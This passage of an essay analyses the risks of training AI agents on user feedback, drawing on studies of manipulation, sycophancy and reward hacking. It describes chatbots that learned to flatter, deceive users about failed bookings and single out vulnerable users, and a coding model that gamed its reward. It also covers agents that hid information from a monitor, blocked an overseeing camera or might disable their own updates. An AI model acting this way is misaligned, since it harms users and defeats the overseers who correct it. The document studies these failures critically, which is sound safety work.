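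Their main safeguard is that users keep adjusting the reward. Carroll and colleagues doubt that periodic retraining is enough, because a person whose wishes have changed may ask for more of the same. Once Bob believes in the conspiracies, his feedback confirms the reward function that led the system to convert him. An outside observer might call this a failure of the feedback loop, although judging only by his feedback, the system appears to have converged on what he wants.

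These are toy examples, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers to make a point. They also assume the agent knows exactly how people's wishes change, which they think strengthens their case, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes should count, and machines might learn to do so acceptably too.

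### An experiment with simulated users

Whether training on feedback actually produces manipulation is an empirical question. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested it with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe, and prepared about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

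| Setting | What happens | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | A user feels tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, theft or violence | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | To claim success, or talk the user out of the booking |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To play down the risks, so that more users try it |
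| Politics | A user's question gives away her opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. This is close to the simplest satisfaction-driven loop, except that the feedback trains the chatbot directly instead of adjusting a reward function.

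The original chatbot behaved well in nearly all situations, apart from some of the advice conversations and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The training method used no planning or special means of exploration. It only made slightly better-rated replies more likely in each round, which was enough to undo the safety training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed the same problems.

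In the booking setting, an agent that falsely reports success gets a good rating because the user hasn't yet gone to the theatre. Silver and Sutton's rule of judging an action by its consequences would help if the system asked for the rating after the performance. It would help less in the therapy setting, where some users may stay grateful for the encouragement for a long time.

### Singling out vulnerable users

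At first, Williams and colleagues made every simulated user reward bad behaviour. They considered this unrealistic for the therapy setting, since many real people would prefer a hard truth. So they divided the users into "gameable" users, who could be talked into rating harmful replies highly, and those who could not. Notes in the chatbot's memory described the gameable users as, for example, gullible or too dependent on their therapist.

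When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Training favours this because it rewards giving each group the response that group rates higher. Suppose, for example, that 98 of 100 users rate honest advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while the other two rate honest advice 4 and harmful encouragement 9.

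| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Advise everyone honestly | 7.92 |
| Encourage only the two gameable users | **8.02** |

A developer who tracked the average rating would see a small improvement. With these ratings, the chatbot would score higher on average by encouraging any user it judged more than 55% likely to be gameable, so it would also harm some people by mistake.

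Something like this happened in a follow-up test, where half the users were gameable and both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. In another test, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use the colour, and the harmful behaviour emerged faster than when the notes called people gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the chatbot more careful at first.

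Silver and Sutton's agents would know a great deal about their users, because each would spend years with one person. If an agent's reward depends on that person's feedback, a complaint from a less gullible user would not necessarily correct the agent. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to get worse if developers train a separate version of a model for each user.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

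Williams and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of user feedback while removing the harm. They first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even when it made up three quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests had barely detected the harm even before the safety training was added. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

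They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the vetoes stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to steer users away from booking at all. A customer would soon discover a missing ticket but might never suspect that the assistant had talked her out of a trip because its booking tool was broken.

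The vetoes failed for different reasons in different settings. In the booking and advice conversations, the vetoing model missed much of the subtle steering, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors. In the therapy and political conversations, it caught most of the harm, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through.

The chatbot's written reasoning gave little warning of its harmful replies. When the researchers let it reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. A reader might have noticed that it was willing to manipulate, but would seldom have seen it admit to doing anything wrong.

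The experiment shows that manipulation can emerge but doesn't measure how often it would. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail or for harmful choices to reliably turn out to be enjoyable. The ratings also came from a language model given instructions on how to reason. The researchers did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF made models better at misleading human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

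The 2024 models were also weak by later standards, and it is unclear whether more capable models would behave better or worse. They might retain their safety training better, or they might be better at identifying users whose feedback can be gamed. When Williams and colleagues tried to train on conversations of up to ten turns, the training was too unstable to produce more harm than training on one or two turns. They expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

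### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

Companies have also trained models on feedback from real users. In the month Silver and Sutton's chapter appeared, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

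OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data therefore contributed to the increase in sycophancy but may not have been its only cause.

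Before the release, the automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. The company chose to trust the users' approval over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become fawning. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night its staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

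This episode partly supports Silver and Sutton's view, since people became concerned, OpenAI noticed within days, and the behaviour changed. But the correction didn't come through the feedback signal that had been part of the training. Thumbs ratings and trial users had both favoured the sycophantic model, so a system that automatically followed them would have kept it. OpenAI's staff had to decide that the complaints mattered more than the ratings, and they restored an old model rather than wait for a repaired reward.

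In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the case, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should catch flattery that people tire of, but it would not help Alice, who is still satisfied years later.

### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test, in which researchers trained a model on the hearts that users can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers fitted a reward model to a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would receive one.

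The researchers had some reason to trust hearts as a signal. New users who gave more hearts were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained to win hearts, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The helpfulness and safety rewards, both learned from experts' judgements, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight on hearts varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

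| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Training on hearts increased the number of hearts, but the absolute change was small. The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The model's replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

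People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model had learned a real pattern, but it reflected the timing of hearts more than what users wanted from a reply.

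In Han and colleagues' measurements, the version of the model that gained 28% more hearts lost 16% of its helpfulness score, although their introduction states that hearts rose by up to 28% while the model remained helpful and safe. That description better fits the version with the smaller weight, 0.1, which they prefer.

As with ChatGPT, people outside the loop made this correction. The version that said goodbye too often received the most hearts from real users, so a system that chose weights by heart count would have picked it. The researchers rejected it because they read the conversations and compared the other scores. The study doesn't show what would have happened over several rounds. If users had stopped giving hearts to repeated goodbyes, a refitted reward model might have corrected the habit by itself.

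### A coding model trained on live use

Composer, a model that writes software inside the Cursor code editor, may be the deployed system closest to Silver and Sutton's proposal. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the model on what its users do. Daily Dose of DS dates the account to March 2026. In a cycle that takes about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it against a set of tests and releases the new version.

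The user feedback that trains Cursor's Composer model is better grounded than a heart reaction. Among other measures, Cursor tracks whether the model's edits stay in the user's code, and a user who keeps an edit has usually had some chance to see whether it works. In a live comparison, users kept 2.28% more of Composer's edits after this training and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Composer also found ways to game the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because discarded examples weren't penalised. Cursor's staff fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer then found a subtler exploit. It put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. It would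 have edited less and less if the staff hadn't noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward function.

A robot in an assistance game asks questions because the answers help it serve the person, whereas Composer asked them because asking was safer than attempting an edit. A user who receives a single sensible question can't tell which reason prompted it, which is probably why the problem showed up in the overall rate of edits before anyone could have traced it to individual complaints.

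Jackson and colleagues think live training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to get away with, because real users want their work done. They also think developers can use each hack as a bug report to improve the training. This is the best practical support so far for Silver and Sutton's claim that people can correct a reward by trial and error. But in both cases Jackson and colleagues describe, employees interpreted the evidence and rewrote the rules. They also write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know whether the reward captures what users want.

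User feedback is also easier to trust in programming, because the users are often experts who can check the result and errors tend to show up when the code runs. An agent that works as a fitness coach would have neither expert users nor quick results. Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before anyone looks at the outcome, which would make feedback rarer but more informative.

### Users who disagree

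So far each rating has come from the person the agent was serving. If several people share an agent, somebody has to decide how to combine their ratings. Suppose a couple share an AI fitness coach. She rates one training plan 9 and he rates it 4, while both rate another plan 6. The first plan has the higher average (6.5 against 6), but comparing each plan's lower rating, to protect the less satisfied partner, favours the second (6 against 4).

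Missing ratings can distort either rule. If he gives up on the coach and stops rating it, the first plan's average and lowest rating both become 9. This can also happen with millions of users, because people who dislike a product tend to leave. An agent could therefore improve its ratings by driving away the people it serves worst. Users give hearts to one in a thousand of the Meta chatbot's replies, mostly in particular kinds of conversation, so people who use it for other things have less influence on what it learns.

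Carroll and colleagues note that combining the wishes of different people resembles combining one person's wishes over time. Applied to a group, their most cautious rule would let the agent do only what everyone prefers to having no agent, so each person would have a veto. That might suit a couple, but in a town somebody would nearly always object, and the agent could do nothing.

### People who never rate the agent

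The hardest cases involve people who don't use the agent, like the paperclip factory's neighbours, because the loop that Silver and Sutton describe collects feedback only from users.

In one conversation from Williams and colleagues' experiment, a pharmacist with a gambling habit is thinking of taking medication from her workplace to sell. The trained chatbot calls her plan clever and tells her how to hide it. She gives good feedback because she got the permission she wanted, but her employer and anyone who takes the stolen medication give none. The sycophantic GPT-4o had a milder form of the same fault when it fuelled users' anger, since the people they were angry with couldn't rate its replies.

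User feedback can even work against people other than the user. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. Many refusals protect someone else. Removing such examples from the data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the penalties. In effect, the experts who had judged replies for safety represented the interests of everyone the user might harm.

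Silver and Sutton would call this prejudgement, because the experts rate a reply before anyone has acted on it. But there may be no good alternative for protecting outsiders. Judging replies by their consequences would mean waiting until somebody had been robbed or hurt and hoping the victim complained to the right company. The pharmacist's employer would probably notice the missing stock and suspect the staff, but would have no reason to think a chatbot was involved.

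A developer could reduce an agent's reward each time an outsider complains. The agent would then benefit from shifting harm to people who are less likely to complain. A factory agent might move its night shift from a street of homeowners to a site beside a hostel, whose guests leave after a few days and don't know whom to call. The complaints would stop even though the factory was just as noisy. Rivals could also send false complaints to slow the factory down. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that some users may give feedback strategically to steer a model towards harm.

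Grounded signals have an advantage here. A noise meter outside the hostel would record noise from the night shift even if no guest complained, and the reward network could take its readings as an input. But someone would first have to realise that the guests needed a meter. Silver and Sutton's account relies on people's complaints to reveal such gaps, and the guests are the people least likely to complain.

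## Whether correction comes in time

Even honest feedback can arrive too late. OpenAI took about four days to withdraw its sycophantic model, which was too late for people who had already acted on its advice. In Silver and Sutton's paperclip example, people object while some harm can still be prevented. Whether a correction comes in time depends on how long it takes and how much damage the agent can do in the meantime.

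### Three delays

A reward function can only score what has already happened. For example, a health assistant might earn most of its reward from the daily steps of a user whose sore knees have lately kept her at home.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant advises her to take anti-inflammatory tablets every day, and she starts walking again |
| 60 | A routine blood test shows that her kidneys are working less well, and she tells the assistant |
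| 67 | The weekly fine-tuning makes the reward network penalise the tablets |
| 81 | After two weeks of learning from the new reward, the assistant stops recommending them |

In this invented case, it took 59 days to notice the harm, 7 to update the reward and 14 for the assistant to relearn. A developer could fine-tune the reward every night, although ratings would then often reflect behaviour the assistant had learned from an older reward. Pausing the assistant on day 60 would avoid both later delays, as would the user stopping the tablets. But nothing she could report would have shortened the first 59 days, because she felt better than before and rated the assistant highly.

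The same delay in correction does more damage when harm grows faster. Suppose the agent running a paperclip factory uses 1% of a region's steel and doubles its use every ten days. If a correction takes 40 days, the factory will be using 16% by then. If a more capable agent doubles its use every five days, it will need all the steel by day 34, and the same correction will come too late. A feedback loop that has worked for years could therefore fail after the agent is upgraded, even though nobody has changed the loop.

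Corrections can also make the next problem harder to notice. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that learns to make money with a computer and discovers ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A scanner detects the malicious code. If developers then train the agent to avoid setting off the scanner, it may learn to disguise the code rather than stop using ransomware. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

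Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in January 2025 that people could probably still detect and patch reward hacking before it caused a catastrophe. They expected this to change as systems became more capable, especially if models could copy themselves.

### Plans that need to work only once

Learning from a mistake helps when there will be later decisions to improve. The fitness coach's user lost a few nights' sleep to midnight walks, but her complaints could improve the coach's advice for years. If a health assistant recommends a fatal dose and its user takes it, she can't give feedback. Other people's assistants could still learn from her death if they shared a reward function, much as doctors learn about a drug's dangers from the first patients it harms. Sharing a reward function wouldn't help if the mistake harmed everyone at once.

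Some plans would also prevent later correction. Byrnes argues that if an agent edits its own reward function or sends a copy of itself elsewhere, a reward that arrives afterwards comes too late to correct it.

An agent doesn't need to be good at disabling updates if it gets enough chances. If it tries once a month and each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that it succeeds within three years is

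$$1-0.98^{36}\approx 52\%$$

Failed attempts would warn people, who would probably shut the agent down long before the 36th. The calculation is worrying only if they miss the attempts, or if they respond to each one by blocking only the method the agent used. But a good planner might give no warning, because it could wait until its world model predicted success. This is why Byrnes expects debugging by trial and error to fail eventually.

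### Whether slow experiments buy time

Silver and Sutton hope that the time physical experiments take will act as "a natural brake" on AI's self-improvement. This is a good argument about drug trials. If a drug takes two years to damage the liver, a faster computer won't reveal the damage in a week, unless someone already has an accurate model of the drug's effect on the liver. But the wait delays evidence of harm as well as the agent's progress. Patients can't complain about damage that hasn't appeared, so people have more time to respond but don't yet know what is wrong.

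Physical time limits how fast an experiment can finish more than how many experiments can run at once. A company with 100,000 health assistants would collect about 270 years of users' experience every day. It would still have to wait ten years to see a ten-year effect, but it could learn about short-term effects very quickly.

Waiting for physical experiments slows agents less in software and mathematics. AlphaProof didn't have to wait for laboratory results, and Cursor can release a retrained coding model about every five hours. Much of the work of improving AI systems is also writing code and running experiments on computers. Chips and data centres take longer to build, which may slow progress, but an agent can learn a great deal on existing computers.

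Silver and Sutton also expect agents to discover new materials, drugs and technologies at an unprecedented pace. They suggest that an agent looking for a stronger material could get its reward from a simulator, which would avoid some physical tests. The brake would work as they hope only if it slowed self-improvement more than it slowed these discoveries. The opposite seems more likely, since drug research needs patients and much of AI research doesn't.

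Silver's own company may benefit little from this safeguard. Huang and Lin write that its agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", which suggests that much of the training will be in simulation. The company wants to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, according to Kahn, and those programs learned from simulated games. An agent trained this way could gain experience as fast as the company's computers allowed. Since the company is aiming for superintelligence, people might particularly want a safeguard on its agents.

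Simulation does have a safety advantage, because developers can watch an agent make dangerous mistakes where nobody gets hurt, then change the reward and start again. They could also give the agent a chance to disable its updates and see whether it does. Farquhar and colleagues point out that training in a simulator also gives an agent no incentive to exploit real-world features that the simulator leaves out.

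But an agent can't learn in a simulator to avoid a danger that the simulator leaves out. If simulated users never get kidney disease, a health assistant won't learn from them that its tablets can cause it. A capable agent might also recognise the simulation and behave well only there. Because Silver and Sutton want agents to keep learning in the real world, their agents could also start earning reward there from exploits that didn't exist in the simulator.

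### Approval before the outcome

Farquhar and colleagues propose relying less on feedback that arrives after the event. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains an agent to look only one step ahead, while an overseer rewards steps that seem useful for the future. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must judge each step without seeing what it leads to. The agent learns the policy

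$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\left[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the expected sum of later rewards in place of $r^A$.

For example, an AI fitness coach might order a machine that shakes its user's step tracker. Suppose the coach loses 1 point for the order and later gains 50 from the false steps. Ordinary training makes the order worth 49 points. Under MONA, the later points don't count towards the order, and an overseer who sees no use for the machine gives no approval, so the order is worth −1. This discourages the scheme even if the overseer never discovers what the machine was for. The coach may also lose 2 points in missed steps for recommending a rest day, but if the overseer adds 5 because rest prevents injuries, it still learns to recommend one.

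Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives the agent no incentive to control later situations or rewards. A coach trained this way would therefore gain nothing by preventing a later correction. But they warn that a model could still pursue long-term schemes for reasons other than this training.

Researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks in which an agent could cheat by combining several steps. Both methods received the same feedback in each task.

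| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests for a program, then writes code to pass them | Wrote tests that were correct but too easy, then code that passed them without solving the problem | Earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests |
| A language model removes the applicant's nationality from a loan application, then makes a decision from the new text | Hid clues to the nationality in the text and used them | Did about as well as possible without using nationality |
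| An agent on a grid should push one box into a hole, under a camera that then ends the task | Blocked the camera so that it could score twice | Pushed in one box |

The researchers designed the loan task so that nationality always indicated the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A second model, the monitor, penalised any mention of nationality, but the ordinary agent learned to convey it through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's debts as very low relative to her income. For an English applicant with identical finances, it stressed how little money she had left. The monitor almost never flagged these descriptions.

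These results show that changing how an agent learns from feedback can prevent some kinds of cheating that the overseer doesn't detect. But the tests were small, since the language-model tasks had only two steps each and the longer task took place on a simple grid.

The protection failed when approval depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, a model that was no longer learning made the loan decision, and its score set the approval for the rewritten application. The agent went back to hiding clues to nationality, this time for the other model. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, without using the plan's real consequences.

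This is close to the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to avoid. They prefer measured results because a person can misjudge a good plan, whereas Farquhar and colleagues worry that an agent can learn to manipulate the results. The disagreement arose within Google DeepMind, where Silver also worked at the time. Silver and Sutton thank Rohin Shah, the senior author of *MONA*, for comments on their chapter.

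Seeing the results can still help raters with some problems. For example, Liang and colleagues propose reducing flattery by showing raters the simulated consequences of a model's answer. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this proposal, but would rather find another remedy for flattery than give agents a new reason to manipulate outcomes.

### What the agent gives up

In 2016, AlphaGo, a DeepMind program whose development Silver led, played a Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game baffled top players and looked like a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because the overseer wouldn't have seen its value. A health assistant trained with MONA might miss an unusual treatment that worked for reasons no doctor had thought of.

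MONA's developers believe it could still produce agents that outperform people, since an overseer can often recognise a good plan that she couldn't have devised or carried out. But they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They proposed it for much more capable systems, where it might be worth giving up some good strategies.

Byrnes thinks MONA is too limiting. It is meant to prevent plans that people can't understand. Silver and Sutton welcome such plans, and Byrnes observes that they describe them in language strikingly similar to the MONA paper's. He thinks the same creative long-term planning makes an agent both more capable and more dangerous. He reluctantly agrees with Silver and Sutton that artificial general intelligence will probably need long-term goals.

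Designers could compromise by letting an agent plan a few steps ahead. In the camera task, planning further ahead helped the agent finish when the overseer's predictions were poor, but it also made the agent more likely to block the camera. Better predictions would reduce the need for this compromise.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested overseers that had to learn which actions to approve. The data released with the original study gave these results for ordinary training and a perfect overseer:

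| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned overseer mostly failed to do anything useful. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's results came from single runs. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that can barely do the task has little opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, but it shows that replacing a perfect overseer may be difficult.

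Even a perfect version of MONA wouldn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. An agent could also mislead the overseer about the step it was taking. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make the steps small enough that no single one could do unacceptable harm. This would be hard if the agent could disable its updates with one command.

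A developer could use MONA only for actions whose consequences might be permanent, and let the agent learn from outcomes elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues suggest something similar for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be intolerable. A health assistant could then learn by trial and error which walks its user enjoys, while a doctor judged its advice about medicines in advance. But someone would still have to identify the dangerous actions beforehand, and a developer who thought of the tablets only as a way to get the user walking again might have let the assistant learn about them by trial and error too.
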